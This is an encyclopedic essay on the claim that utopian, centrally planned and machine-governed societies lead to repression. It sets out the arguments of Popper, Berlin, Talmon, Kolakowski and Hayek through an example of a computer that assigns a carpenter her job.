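# Utopia and repression: the dispute over centrally planned and machine-governed societies

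## What the claim says, and what counts as repression

A utopia is a detailed picture of an imaginary society that its author presents as much better than the present one. The English statesman Thomas More coined the word in 1516 as a pun on Greek words for "good place" and "no place". Many philosophers and economists have argued that anyone who sets out to build such a society will end up forcing people to live in it. Communism and fascism led Karl Popper and Jacob Talmon to this view in the 1940s and 1950s, and Friedrich Hayek made a related case against economic planning. Their opponents answer that repression comes from how rulers impose an ideal, or from causes that have nothing to do with ideals. Computers raise the further question of whether handing the plan to a machine would remove the reasons for repression, leave them unchanged, or remove the limits on repression.

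In *Utopia*, More has a traveller named Raphael describe, with admiration, an island without money or private property. People work six hours a day, and each household takes what it needs from the public market without paying. The rules are strict. Nobody may leave his own city's territory without a passport from the prince. Magistrates grant leave "very easily", but they send a man caught without a passport home in disgrace as a fugitive, and they punish a second offence with slavery. A man who has learned two trades may follow the one he prefers, unless the public has more need of the other. Families exchange houses by lot every ten years. Meeting to discuss affairs of state outside the council or the popular assembly is punishable by death, a rule Raphael says is meant to stop the prince and senior magistrates from plotting to enslave the people. It is unclear how much of this More approved.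 At the end of the book, the narrator finds several of the island's customs absurd and wishes, more than he hopes, to see others adopted at home.

Suppose a computer system assigns every adult in a city a flat and a job, based on skills, travelling distances, family size and the city's needs. Its decisions are final. It assigns a carpenter to a laundry on the far side of the city, and she does not want to go. No official made the decision or bears her any ill will. Has the city repressed her? If so, is the founders' hope for a better society to blame?

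### What counts as a utopia

The political scientist Sargent's *In Defense of Utopia* (2006) distinguishes several terms that people often confuse. Strictly, a utopia is a non-existent society described in considerable detail and normally located in a time and place. It is a eutopia if the author meant readers of the time to see it as considerably better than their own society, and a dystopia if the author meant it to seem considerably worse. An anti-utopia uses the same form to criticize utopianism or a particular eutopia. Most people say "utopia" when they mean "eutopia", and the word has that meaning in the dispute over repression too.

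These definitions depend on what the author intended, so a eutopia can contain things that horrify a later reader. Sargent mentions an English dialogue of 1579 in which a judge who takes a bribe has a leg cut off with a wooden saw. A eutopia also doesn't have to be perfect. Edward Bellamy wrote a sequel to *Looking Backward* in which his ideal society had changed, and H. G. Wells described the one in *Men Like Gods* as changing rapidly. The only perfect utopias Sargent can think of are some myths of an earthly paradise and some popular nineteenth-century pictures of heaven.

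The Polish philosopher Kolakowski (1982), in *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered*, uses "utopia" much more narrowly, only for the belief that people can attain a final condition that nobody could surpass and that needs no correction. He adds that human effort must bring this condition about, which rules out paradise after death and kingdoms that God will set up without human help. Yorke, in *Three Archetypes for the Clarification of Utopian Theorizing*, sees no easy answer to whether Dante's *Paradiso* is a utopian work, but Kolakowski's second requirement would exclude it.

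More's island, which gave utopias their name, may not be a utopia in Kolakowski's sense. Its people pray that God will tell them if a better form of government exists, so they do not think they have reached a state with nothing to correct. The city with the job-assigning computer may not be a utopia in this sense either, if its residents revise the program every year.

The definition of utopia settles part of the dispute. If a utopia is a society with nothing left to correct, anyone who objects to it must be mistaken, and the only open question is what to do with her. Coercion then follows almost from the definition. In *Being in Utopia*, the sociologist Levitas (2008) describes similar reasoning in everyday speech, where "utopia" means a perfect but impossible society. A perfect society seems to require perfect inhabitants, and real people are not perfect, so imposing one must mean forcing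 them to change. Her example is the critic John Carey, who wrote that all utopias aim, more or less, "to eliminate real people". The historian J. C. Davis, whom Sargent quotes, includes control in the definition itself, saying that utopians contain human deficiencies through "organisational controls and sanctions". That description fits More's Utopia, but it also fits any state with a criminal code.

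Defenders of utopia can also define it in a way that favors their side. Widmer (1981), in *Utopia and Liberty*, proposes excluding tyrants, apologists for great states and empires, and people whose main commitment is to revolution, arguing that their views contradict any coherent claim to an ideal society. This removes most of the worst cases from the start. A fair test needs a definition that allows a utopia to be either repressive or not, as Sargent's does.

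### Four versions of the claim

The repression claim holds that pursuing a utopia requires coercion, or tends to produce it. People who make it may mean any of four things:

- A utopia is coercive by its nature.
- Coercion is needed to reach a utopia.
- Coercion is needed to keep one going.
- Belief in a utopia makes coercion more likely.

The claim about the nature of utopias is about what descriptions of them contain, so it can be tested by reading those descriptions. One coherent description of a much better society whose members may refuse, object and leave would refute it. Charles Fourier's plans for self-contained communities, from early nineteenth-century France, are a candidate. Kolakowski credits Fourier with seeing that nobody can suppress the human need for variety and with designing his communities to accommodate it, and Widmer calls the schemes decentralist and anti-statist.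 The objection that real people would never live together as Fourier imagined bears on a different claim, that such a community would not last without force, which needs different evidence.

Whether force is needed to reach a utopia depends on who has to join. Sargent counts thousands of existing "intentional communities", meaning groups of five or more adults from more than one family who have chosen to live together for the sake of shared values. Kolakowski names the Jewish kibbutzim as perhaps the most lasting and successful communes. These cases refute the unrestricted claim that reaching a utopia always requires force. They are much weaker evidence against a claim about whole countries, because a person who dislikes the kibbutz can stay out of it, while a farmer cannot opt out when the whole country is being remade. Evidence against that narrower claim would be a country that adopted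 a new order by vote or persuasion and did not penalize those who held out.

A society can also begin by consent and need force later, when the founders' children grow up or the carpenter changes her mind. A utopia that lasted for generations while its members remained free to criticise it and leave would be evidence against the claim. Short-lived communities are poor evidence against it, because its supporters would expect a utopia without compulsion to fall apart. Kolakowski observes that nothing of value has survived from the settlements that early socialists founded in America. Since every state has police, the claim must also mean that a utopia needs more force than other societies do, or needs it against conduct they allow, such as visiting friends in the next town.

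The claim about likelihood is statistical, so no single case, whether a peaceful commune or a murderous regime, can settle it. Testing it requires comparing governments that have utopian aims with otherwise similar governments that do not. If both groups repress people equally, utopian belief does not make repression more likely. Widmer points toward such a comparison when he remarks that some established orders have produced more tyranny, misery and death than revolutionary regimes. But he gives no figures, and totals are a bad measure because established orders have been more numerous and have lasted longer. A researcher would also have to specify which belief is being tested. Sargent, who defends utopias, sees the danger in insisting that one particular utopia is the only correct way to live, so a careful comparison would have to separate that certainty from the vision of an ideal society.

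This last claim is the weakest of the four and probably the hardest to refute. It would still justify caution, though not the word "inevitable".

### Coercion, domination and manipulation

All four versions refer to coercion, but critics of planned societies often mean something else as well. The carpenter's case can turn out in three ways.

Suppose first that the city makes her go. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Guards might carry her to the laundry, which is physical coercion. More probably, the city threatens to stop her food allowance unless she turns up, and she walks there herself to avoid losing it. An offer of double pay would usually not be coercion, because it adds to her options.

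A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, so whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. Robert Nozick, in a 1969 article that still shapes the discussion, distinguished two standards of comparison, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. If the city has only ever fed people who accept their assignments, then "go to the laundry and you will eat" is an offer by the first standard. It is a threat by the second, supposing she has a right to eat in any case. Nozick held that the standard to apply is the course of events the person herself prefers, which here makes the proposal a threat. Kiener also reports Zimmerman's suggestion that an offer can coerce if the one who makes it is actively keeping the other person from something better, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job and blocks her from looking for work elsewhere.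 An authority that assigns every job in a city and forbids private hiring is in much the same position, whatever wage it pays.

Some philosophers hold that only illegitimate threats coerce. Others say that legitimate threats can coerce too, as when a police officer rightly shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot." The repression claim depends on the second definition. Under the first, a planner who thinks the plan is just can deny that its penalties are coercion, and the question of how much force a utopia uses becomes one of whether its laws are good.

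In another version of the story, the carpenter complains and the city lets her go back to carpentry. Nobody has forced or threatened her, yet the city could send her to the laundry tomorrow and she could do nothing to stop it. This is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will and that one cannot check, whether or not it interferes. Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the standard definition from the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the usual example of a slave whose owner happens to be kind or lazy. The slave is still dominated because the owner's good nature does not reduce his capacity to interfere.

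The idea can easily cover too much. Any group of neighbours could combine against the carpenter, and if that possibility alone counted as domination, everyone would always be dominated. So power counts as domination only if it is organised, or at least ready to act, and lacks an effective check. More's island is a mixed case. A traveller who gets his passport has met no force, though he depended on the magistrates' permission. But groups of thirty families elect the lower magistrates every year, and the Utopians can remove a prince they suspect of planning to enslave them. The death penalty for private political meetings makes those checks much harder to use.

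Finally, the city might leave the carpenter's options alone and work on her wishes. Manipulation means changing what people want or believe in ways that bypass their judgment. Telling her truthfully that the hospitals are short of clean sheets is persuasion, since she can weigh the reason and reject it. Filling her screen for months with carpentry accidents and contented laundry workers, chosen because they wear down her resistance, is manipulation. More's Utopians do something close to this with gold. They make chamber pots and slaves' chains out of it so that citizens will despise it, and Raphael reports that they have rooted ambition and faction out of people's minds. The chains work by shame, although one could call the practice education because the Utopians also argue that iron is more useful.

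The three kinds of repression leave different traces. Coercion shows up in court records, prison numbers and guarded borders. Finding domination requires reading the rules, including those nobody has used yet. Manipulation may leave no complaints at all, because if it has worked, the carpenter will say in any survey that she likes the laundry. A low prisoner count is therefore weak evidence that a planned society is free.

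### Central planning and machine government

Under central planning, one authority decides what an economy produces and how it is distributed. An early example appears in Thomas More's *Utopia*, where each town sends three delegates once a year to a council in the capital. The council finds out where provisions are plentiful and where they are scarce, and moves them between towns without payment. It uses no machines. Under machine government, a computer system makes binding public decisions instead of a human official.

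The carpenter's city has both central planning and machine government, but either can exist alone. A planning ministry may use computers for calculations while ministers decide on the plan. A city may also leave wages, rents and production to the market and have a computer rule on tax disputes, building permits and prison terms. The carpenter would choose her own job in that city, but the computer could still refuse her a permit with no appeal.

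Something similar already happens inside private firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers under "algo-bosses", programs that assign workloads and punish slow workers by cutting their paid hours or dismissing them, typically with no way to contest the decision. This is machine direction of labour in a market economy, but not machine government, because the decisions are not public. Pettit and others hold that only agents can dominate, so they would look for the people behind the program, while their critics think a system can dominate without any master. According to Kiener, almost all theorists of coercion make an assumption similar to Pettit's, that only a person or a group can coerce.

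Objections to central planning do not automatically apply to machine government. Hayek argued that no centre can gather the scattered knowledge an economy runs on, but his argument has little bearing on a computer that only settles tax disputes. The complaint that nobody can check the decision applies both to that computer and to one that assigns jobs.

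## The argument that a blueprint for society leads to violence

Hayek's objection to planning is about knowledge. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, objected to how planners choose their goal and what they must do to keep to it. His objection would stand even if they knew everything about the city's flats, laundries and carpenters. The short version is in *Utopia and Violence* (Popper, 1948), an address he had given in Brussels the year before.

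Popper thinks that when two people disagree about something that cannot wait, they can reach a decision mainly in two ways, by argument or by violence. If their interests clash, they can compromise, or one can try to destroy the other's interest. For Popper, a reasonable person is as willing to be convinced as to convince others. Someone who is certain of a truth lacks that willingness, and Popper expects him to turn to violence even if he sets out to convert others gently. As an example, Popper cites the wars that people fought for a religion of love.

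### Why a fixed goal calls for suppression

Popper uses "utopianism" to mean the method of deciding what the ideal society is and then judging all political action by whether it leads there. His argument against this blueprint utopianism has seven steps.

1. An action is rational only in relation to some end. So anyone who wants to act rationally in politics must, it seems, first settle what the ideal state would be like and how society could get there.
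2. Science cannot settle ultimate ends. Physics can tell an engineer how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not which of them to build.
3. People will therefore disagree about the ideal state in ways that argument cannot always resolve. Their differences will partly resemble religious ones.
4. The method works only if one goal prevails, so the utopian must win over his rivals or crush them.
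5. The road is long and the goal has to stay the same throughout. Defeating the rivals once is not enough, and the utopian must as far as possible stamp out the memory of their views.
6. A period of rebuilding is a period of social change, in which ideas change too. A goal that attracted many people at the start may attract fewer later, and the steps already taken may lead away from what they now prefer.
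7. The utopian can prevent such changes of mind only by violence, in which Popper includes propaganda, the suppression of criticism and the annihilation of opposition.

Popper rejects the idea that rational politics needs an ultimate goal. He attributes it to utopians and works out its consequences.

Suppose the founders of the carpenter's city wanted everyone to eat together, and spent thirty years building dining halls and flats without kitchens. Their children would rather cook at home. If the city lets them, it has to rebuild most of its housing, and the founders' sacrifices have produced something nobody wants. If it keeps to the plan, it has to change what the children want or stop them from acting on it.

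That need not mean arresting them. The city could flood their screens with stories about kitchen fires and lonely suppers, which would be manipulation rather than coercion. Popper calls both violence. A blog essay, *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, objects that this stretches the word. It argues that if a regime could bring people to agree with it sincerely, the objection to it would be the damage to free thought. Popper's reasoning still holds if we accept this criticism, but its conclusion has to become that the utopian must either coerce people or manipulate them.

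Popper also had an argument that does not depend on disagreement about ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* draws it from his two wartime works, *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. A plan to remake a whole society will have unforeseen effects, partly because the people who staff its institutions have their own habits and ideas. The planners start to improvise, and eventually they try to mould people to suit the society rather than the reverse. This requires enormous power, which becomes concentrated among a few people, and others become afraid to criticise. The planners then stop receiving reports of what is going wrong.

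In the Brussels address Popper says that the utopian method is "likely to produce violence", but his argument implies something stronger. Its steps contain a "must" and an "only way", and if they hold, reaching a utopia requires force or something like it. Popper does not say that utopias are coercive by nature, but the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf did. Dahrendorf wrote that utopia is a complete alternative to the existing world and therefore "of necessity a closed society", whose builders must first wipe the canvas clean. He had planned a book called *Nineteen Eighty-Nine* as an answer to Orwell but dropped it because he could find no way out for Winston Smith, the hero of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But Smith lives in a dystopia, so his fate is poor evidence about benevolent societies. H. G. Wells described a complete alternative that kept changing, so completeness alone does not make a society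 closed.

### Long-term policy and concrete evils

Popper's argument is weakest where it moves from the need for a constant aim to violence. A government that sets up a pension system or builds a flood barrier also needs its goal to last for decades, and voters may change their minds. Its ministers do not have to silence anyone. They can lose an election, and their successors can stop the work. A dispute about ends does not have to lead to violence when argument fails to settle it, since people also vote, compromise and go their separate ways. If Popper's reasoning applied to every long project, it would also apply to the international court and international police force that he recommends in the same address.

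A defender of Popper could reply that stopping an ordinary policy halfway wastes only part of the effort, since a half-finished hospital-building programme still leaves some hospitals. Under blueprint utopianism, each step has value only because of where it leads, so a change of goal makes all the earlier sacrifices pointless. This difference is real, but it does not neatly separate utopias from reforms. A half-built canal is also useless, yet nobody thinks that canal projects lead to tyranny. A planner could also aim at an ideal society while taking only steps that would be worth taking anyway, and Popper's argument gives no reason to expect violence from her.

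Popper shows that a utopian cannot both let people change their minds and be sure of reaching his goal, but he does not show which of the two the utopian would give up. The utopian could abandon the project, even if the half-finished work is worthless. To conclude that utopianism leads to violence, Popper needs a further premise, perhaps that rulers who have asked people to suffer for a goal would rather use force than admit that the suffering was for nothing. That is plausible, but only evidence about rulers can support it, and much depends on whether anyone can remove them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people get rid of bad governments without bloodshed. Voters who still had that power could remove a utopian party before it resorted to violence.

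Popper's point about ends applies to computers as much as to ministers. A computer might find the cheapest way to feed a city from common kitchens. But if he is right, no calculation can establish that eating together is better than cooking at home, so someone still has to choose, and others may still object. He thought false rationalists were drawn to "huge machines and Utopian social worlds" because both appeal to people who claim power on the basis of superior intellect.

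He recommends working against concrete evils instead of following a blueprint. He would guarantee everyone a minimum income, build hospitals and medical schools, and fight illiteracy as one fights crime. People suffer these evils now and can describe them, and others can check what they say, so it is easier to agree about them than about an ideal nobody has seen. He leaves happiness to private effort. He also rules out treating one generation's misery as a means to a later generation's happiness, however great that happiness and however many people would enjoy it. His method is piecemeal reform, which means changing one institution, watching what happens and adjusting. A government that changes twenty institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which result.

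*Popper's Critique of Utopianism* doubts that people agree about evils much more than they do about ideals. People rank evils differently, and what they count as an evil changes over time. Sexual harassment and bullying, for example, once hardly counted as public problems. But Popper's argument requires only that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals, which seems right for hunger and epidemics. A harder case is an evil on which a whole economy rests, such as slavery in a plantation colony, because abolishing it both removes a concrete misery and remakes the society.

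Popper himself had trouble applying his distinction between piecemeal and utopian social engineering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when he wrote his wartime books, he regarded the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as piecemeal. He later became an unambiguous opponent of Soviet communism. Still, if Popper could class early Soviet policy as piecemeal, other people will struggle to apply the distinction to a programme that is still under way.

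Popper says he does not reject ideals as such. He denies that political ideals are always out of reach, and mentions that people once dogmatically declared civil peace under non-tyrannical institutions to be impossible.

### Conflicting goods

Popper argued that people will not agree on the ideal society. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, argued that no such ideal exists. In his address *On the Pursuit of the Ideal* (The New York Review of Books, 1988), he describes finding the same three assumptions in the Russian novelists, Plato, the Stoics and the reformers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. On this view, the answers together would show what a perfect life is, even if people are too weak or foolish ever to live it.

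Machiavelli shook Berlin's belief that the answers were compatible. A republic like ancient Rome needs proud and forceful citizens. Christian morality requires humility and the acceptance of suffering, and people who live by it will not build such a republic or survive long among those who do. Machiavelli had his own preference, but he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two. Berlin also learned from the philosophers Vico and Herder that whole cultures live by different ultimate values, and that one cannot rank Homer's Greece and modern Europe on a single scale.

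Berlin arrived at value pluralism, the view that genuine goods conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct for everyone. He distinguishes this from relativism, which treats a difference in values like one person's taste for champagne and another's for coffee, with nothing more to discuss. A pluralist can understand why someone would live by values the pluralist does not share, and can also criticise those values. Berlin also thinks there are limits to what can be a value. If a man worships wood only because it is wood, and can say no more about it, Berlin does not know what the man means.

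If goods conflict in this way, no society can contain all of them in full. Berlin calls the idea of such a society "conceptually incoherent" in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, as published in his book *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*. A society sometimes has to limit liberty so that the hungry can eat or other people can be free, and it may be impossible to make up for the loss.

So far there is nothing here about violence. Someone who spends his life trying to square the circle is pursuing an impossibility and hurts nobody. The violence comes from a practical argument, which First Things' *The One and the Many* summarises: a person who thinks a final solution is possible may be willing to pay a very high price for it, or to make others pay. One can put this as a calculation, though Berlin did not. Let *V* be the value of the final society, *p* the chance that a policy brings it about, and *C*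 the cost in present suffering. Someone who simply weighs gains against losses will approve the policy when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

If *V* is the happiness of everyone who will ever live, it has no obvious upper limit, and the policy passes for any finite *C*, even when *p* is tiny. According to pluralism, the chance of a perfect society is zero, so the victims suffer for nothing. Schneiderman (2014) quotes a passage in which Berlin uses the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Berlin says that the eggs go on breaking but no omelette appears, and that the search for the one true ideal "invariably leads to coercion".

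"Invariably" is too strong, as Berlin's own examples show. The Stoics believed in a single correct answer but thought that anyone could reach it by living according to reason, which left nothing for a ruler to enforce. Tolstoy found his answer in the Sermon on the Mount. Plato wanted to give the people who knew the answer power over those who did not. A belief in harmony leads to coercion only if the believer also thinks that a few people know the answer on behalf of the rest and may sacrifice lives for it. A believer who accepts Popper's ban on making one person miserable for the sake of another's happiness must reject that sacrifice. Berlin's argument is best read as supporting the claim that utopian belief makes coercion more likely when the believer also holds those other views.

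Berlin's argument also applies only to claims of perfection. The founders of the carpenter's city might acknowledge that giving up the choice of jobs for security is a loss. Their city would then be coherent by Berlin's standards. A pluralist could still object that the carpenter ranks the two goods differently and that nobody has shown her ranking to be mistaken.

### One truth in politics

The Israeli historian Jacob Talmon traced the political history of the belief in a single answer. In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), he describes two kinds of democracy that grew out of the same eighteenth-century ideas. Liberal democrats treat politics as trial and error and leave large parts of life outside it. Totalitarian democrats believe that there is only one truth in politics and that history is leading everyone towards a harmonious order, and they treat all thought and action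 as politically significant.

According to this argument, belief in one true social order leads to force because it treats an opponent as mistaken, not as someone with different interests with whom the state should bargain. The true order is supposed to serve her real interests too, so she and the state ought never to conflict. When they do, the state has a duty to make her obey, and its officials can say that they are setting her free. If she still refuses after hearing the arguments, only force is left. Talmon traced this thinking from the French philosophers to the Terror of 1793–94, when a single party ruled in the people's name, and then to the communists, who extended it to property. On this account, a popular mandate is no protection, because mass enthusiasm sustains such a regime.

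Popper argues that utopians use force because nobody can prove their goal right, while Talmon argues that they use it because they are sure the goal is right. The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. If the goal could be proved like a theorem, most people would accept it and few would need to be forced. Someone who doubted the goal would hesitate to kill for it. The danger therefore comes from people who are certain of the goal but cannot convince others by argument.

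Certainty alone does not lead to violence. Mathematicians think that a well-posed problem has one right answer, but they do not imprison colleagues who get it wrong. A political believer needs further reasons to use force, for instance that the matter is urgent or that a few people's error will ruin everyone. Someone who believes there is one best way to live may also believe that people must choose it freely, because virtue under threat is worthless. Talmon's argument therefore supports the claim that a blueprint makes violence more likely. It also gives some support to the claim that a utopia needs force to keep going, since each new generation can produce dissenters. His evidence is that certain ideas came before certain regimes, which does not show that the ideas caused the terror.

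### Enforced fraternity

Kolakowski had lived in socialist Poland, where the government expelled him from his chair at Warsaw University in 1968 for political reasons. In his lecture, he treats the ideal of perfect and everlasting human brotherhood as the permanent core of utopian thinking, and he asks what happens when a government tries to bring it about.

Kolakowski does not think people can live in universal brotherhood. One can imagine such a brotherhood among wolves, he says, because a wolf's needs are limited. But human needs grow without any definable limit, and free, inventive people will always want things that clash. Only people who had stopped wanting anything new could live without conflict. The eighteenth-century writer Dom Deschamps accepted this. In his ideal society, people are interchangeable, and Kolakowski thinks it is probably the most consistent utopia anyone has devised.

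Most utopians would rather educate people into brotherhood, but Kolakowski remarks that Christianity has been trying to do that for two thousand years without encouraging results. So when utopians turn to practical proposals, they try to create brotherhood through institutions, which he calls the surest way to totalitarian despotism. The police can stop people from expressing a conflict, but they cannot remove its causes. The government has promised a society without conflict, so it must present its failure as a victory, which takes what he calls "a huge machinery of lie".

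His examples predate the Soviet Union. The Paris Commune of 1871 announced that it had abolished compulsory military service and, in the same statement, that every citizen belonged to the National Guard. The Russian revolutionary Tkachev wanted a revolutionary elite to abolish all elites. In the carpenter's city, the founders might declare that quarrels over housing ended when private property did. Recording such a quarrel would then contradict the city's doctrine, so a clerk would probably leave it out of his report. After a few years, the rulers might not know how much quarrelling there was.

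Kolakowski's argument that a utopia needs coercion to keep going is strong against a government that has promised the end of conflict. It is weaker against other utopias. Fourier expected rivalry in his communities and planned for it, so his followers would have had no reason to hide it. "Institutionalised fraternity" is also a loose description. A state that taxes healthy people to treat sick ones forces them to do what brothers might do freely, and many states do this without becoming despotic, presumably because they require people to pay the tax but not to feel affection. Kolakowski's argument applies to governments that demand brotherly feeling or punish people for showing that they lack it.

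He does not blame the dream of perfection either. Descriptions of heaven on earth were in themselves harmless literary exercises, he says, and they became poisonous when revolutionaries combined them with three beliefs:

- There is a technique for forcing the door of paradise, so an enlightened elite can impose brotherhood by decree. This provides a basis for tyranny.
- The glorious future already exists in some higher sense and is more real than the present. People who think so can despise the living, who count for little beside the generations to come.
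- The revolution begins an entirely new time and owes nothing to the past, which excuses cultural vandalism.

This makes Kolakowski's version of the claim about likelihood easier to test than Berlin's. A historian can find out whether a movement's leaders believed in rule by an elite, what they said about people alive at the time, and how they treated old books and churches. His version also helps explain why the founders of the kibbutzim, who had socialist ideals but did not fill their communes by decree, could pursue fraternity without tyranny.

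### Ideals without a blueprint

Kolakowski wants to keep the ideal of fraternity. He borrows Kant's distinction between a constitutive idea, which here means a condition that people set out to bring about, and a regulative idea, which gives them a direction but is never achieved. He concludes that fraternity is "disastrous as a political program but is indispensable as a guiding sign." A government that never expects to achieve its ideal cannot tell today's victims that achieving it will make up for their suffering. Popper gives ideals a smaller role. He allows that a vision of a good society may inspire people, but he tells them not to think that they are obliged to work for it.

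Kolakowski also worries that people can too easily use arguments like his own to accept any oppression or blatant injustice that does not come with utopian slogans. For centuries, defenders of existing orders cited the wickedness of human nature to oppose social reform and democratic institutions as well as utopian schemes. The early Calvinists built a highly oppressive order on the belief that people are thoroughly corrupt. Kolakowski still prefers a society that runs mainly on greed to one that runs on compulsory solidarity. But he thinks a culture needs both utopians and sceptics, and that the two will never be reconciled.

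Berlin may himself have been a kind of utopian. Hiruta (2016), in *An 'Anti-utopian Age'?*, disputes Russell Jacoby's 2005 argument that Berlin and Hannah Arendt, together with Popper, Talmon and the historian Norman Cohn, turned political thought against utopia. Arendt was a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany and settled in the United States. In Hiruta's reading, she and Berlin each idealised the country that had taken them in. Berlin pictured England as tolerant, private and a little untidy, with a people who had no taste for fanaticism, while Arendt pictured America as a republic whose citizens enjoy deciding public business together and hold to the promises in their constitution.

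Hiruta calls the ideal societies of Berlin and Arendt half-realised utopias. Both writers based them on existing customs and institutions, so nobody would have to sweep away the old society first, and neither proposed forcing anyone to live up to them. Their work suggests that one can admire an ideal society without adopting the method Popper criticised. "Utopia" may not be the right word, however, because Sargent's definition requires a society described in considerable detail, and Hiruta notes that Berlin said little about health, housing, employment or industry.

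Both writers also feared forms of tyranny that could arise without a blueprint. Berlin thought a nation humiliated by outsiders could turn to an aggressive nationalism with a sense of mission, as he believed Germany did after Napoleon. Arendt feared a repeat of what happened to Germany's democracy between the wars, when lonely people who took little part in politics supported a totalitarian movement. If they were right, a country could give up every utopian plan and still become a dictatorship.

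Berlin's and Arendt's responses to the student protests of 1968 showed what their ideals could lead them to overlook. Students in New York accused their elders of tolerating the Vietnam War and the oppression of black Americans. Berlin, who was teaching in the city part-time, found the students barbaric and ignorant and longed for "some bourgeois stability". Arendt sided with them and saw them as courageous citizens. But Hiruta reports that critics have also faulted her picture of America, citing her apparent inability to understand the country's racism.

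## The argument that central planning leads to coercion

Berlin and Arendt feared kinds of tyranny that could arise without a blueprint, and the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought he had found another. Hayek became a professor at the London School of Economics in 1931. Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, writes that much of the British intelligentsia lost faith in capitalism during that decade and hoped for a planned economy that would preserve democracy and personal freedom. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that a planned economy could not preserve them.

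He objected to the central planning of a whole economy, and his argument is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a country has voted for a planned economy, and its new planning board has 100,000 tonnes of steel to divide between housing and hospitals.

### Agreeing to plan without agreeing on a plan

The voters chose planning because they expected it to make them better off. During the campaign they could all agree that the steel should serve the "common welfare", but the board cannot work out from that phrase how many tonnes the hospitals should get. A couple living with her parents wants flats, and a man waiting for an operation wants hospital beds. Hayek compares such voters to people who commit to a journey together without agreeing where to go, and may end up on one most of them do not want.

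In a market, builders and hospitals bid for steel, and the country never has to decide collectively which of them matters more. Under central planning, it has to make such decisions about everything it produces. Hayek says this would require a complete ethical code, ranking every need of every person. No such code exists, and he thinks nobody could write one, because each of us knows only a tiny part of what other people need.

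So parliament has to choose, and majority voting is poorly suited to this. Hayek points out that every member may want some plan while no particular plan can win a majority against having none. For example, three parties of equal size might each want nearly all the steel for a different use, one for city flats, one for hospitals and one for farm cottages. If each would rather leave the steel to the market than adopt a rival's plan, every plan loses to no plan by two to one. Voting clause by clause doesn't help, because there might be majorities for 50,000 tonnes for flats, 40,000 for hospitals and 30,000 for cottages, which is 20,000 tonnes more than the country has.

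One objection is that parliaments divide money between housing and hospitals every year, and parties that dislike each other's budgets still bargain because having no budget is worse. Hayek answers that the parts of an economic plan have to fit together, and a compromise between conflicting views will not make them fit. Steel for a hospital is wasted without cement, electricians and nurses, so changing one clause disrupts hundreds of others. This is a good answer if the plan covers the whole economy, but if the government controls only steel, the hospital can buy its cement on the market, and parliament could probably settle the plan by compromise.

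This argument is separate from Hayek's better-known one about scattered knowledge. Even if the planning board knew exactly how many people needed flats and how many needed operations, it would still have to decide who comes first.

### Officials with discretion

Hayek argued that people start to call parliament a "talking shop" and want experts to take over when it fails to produce a plan they have voted for. Similar ideas were already in circulation. In 1932 Harold Laski, a socialist political scientist at Hayek's university, suggested that a Labour government should pass laws in general terms and let ministries fill in the details by order. A year later Laski wrote that parliamentary government could continue only if the Conservatives guaranteed not to repeal Labour's work after winning an election.

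Hayek has no objection to delegation when parliament has settled the aim. Parliament can decide to build a bridge and leave the design to engineers. A general also has wide powers, but his one goal is to win. The steel board has no such single goal. It has to decide how many flats a hospital is worth, and its decisions become the country's scale of values. On this view, wartime planning is a poor guide to peacetime planning, since most people put victory first during a war.

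Parliament also cannot constrain the board with general rules. The chapter on law in *The Road to Serfdom* compares general laws to a highway code, which lets drivers know what to expect without dictating where they go. No rule of that kind can settle in advance how many pigs a country should rear or how many buses it should run. Requiring the board to be fair does not help either, because fairness does not determine whether a health service should pay its nurses more or treat more patients when it cannot do both.

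Parliament can still criticise the board or reject its whole plan. But criticism will achieve little if no majority supports a different plan and the board can say that any part people dislike is essential to the rest. Voters can then only choose who holds the power. Hayek thinks that limits on power, not its source, keep it from being arbitrary, so an elected board could be as arbitrary as any other. In Pettit's terms, such arbitrary power is domination, even if every member of the board means well.

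### How control of steel becomes control of lives

Some planners replied that the board would control only economic matters. Stuart Chase, an American advocate of planning, wrote that political democracy could survive if it stayed out of economic matters. Hayek answered that hardly anyone has purely economic ends. People want money and materials for something else, such as a chapel, a newspaper or a visit to a sister abroad. A board that controls all the steel, paper and transport decides which of these are possible, without having to ban any. He gave the example of foreign currency controls, which seem to concern only bankers but can stop a person from travelling abroad or buying foreign books. Hayek wrote that continental experience had taught thoughtful people to see such controls as "the decisive advance on the path to totalitarianism".

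Work matters even more to him than consumption. Suppose the board gives most of the steel to hospitals, and the country needs fewer house carpenters. In a market, their wages would fall and some would move to other work. If the state has guaranteed everyone's income, carpenters no longer have that incentive to leave, so the board has to order them to. It could instead set the wage for each trade and let people apply, but then someone without the standard qualifications could not get a start by offering to work for less, as she might with a private employer.

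The argument now concerns coercion in the ordinary sense. Hayek quotes a remark that the last resort of a competitive economy is the bailiff and that of a planned economy is the hangman. A private firm's last resort against a worker who refuses to comply is to dismiss her, and she can then look for another job. If the state employs everybody, she has no other employer to go to.

This part of the argument is strong if the authority controls everything, because the carpenter then has no other employer to turn to. It gets weaker with every employer that remains independent of the state. The argument also has a gap, because a board could own all the factories and still let people choose their jobs and spend their wages freely, adjusting production to their choices. Some socialists proposed this.

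### Who takes the jobs, and what they tell the public

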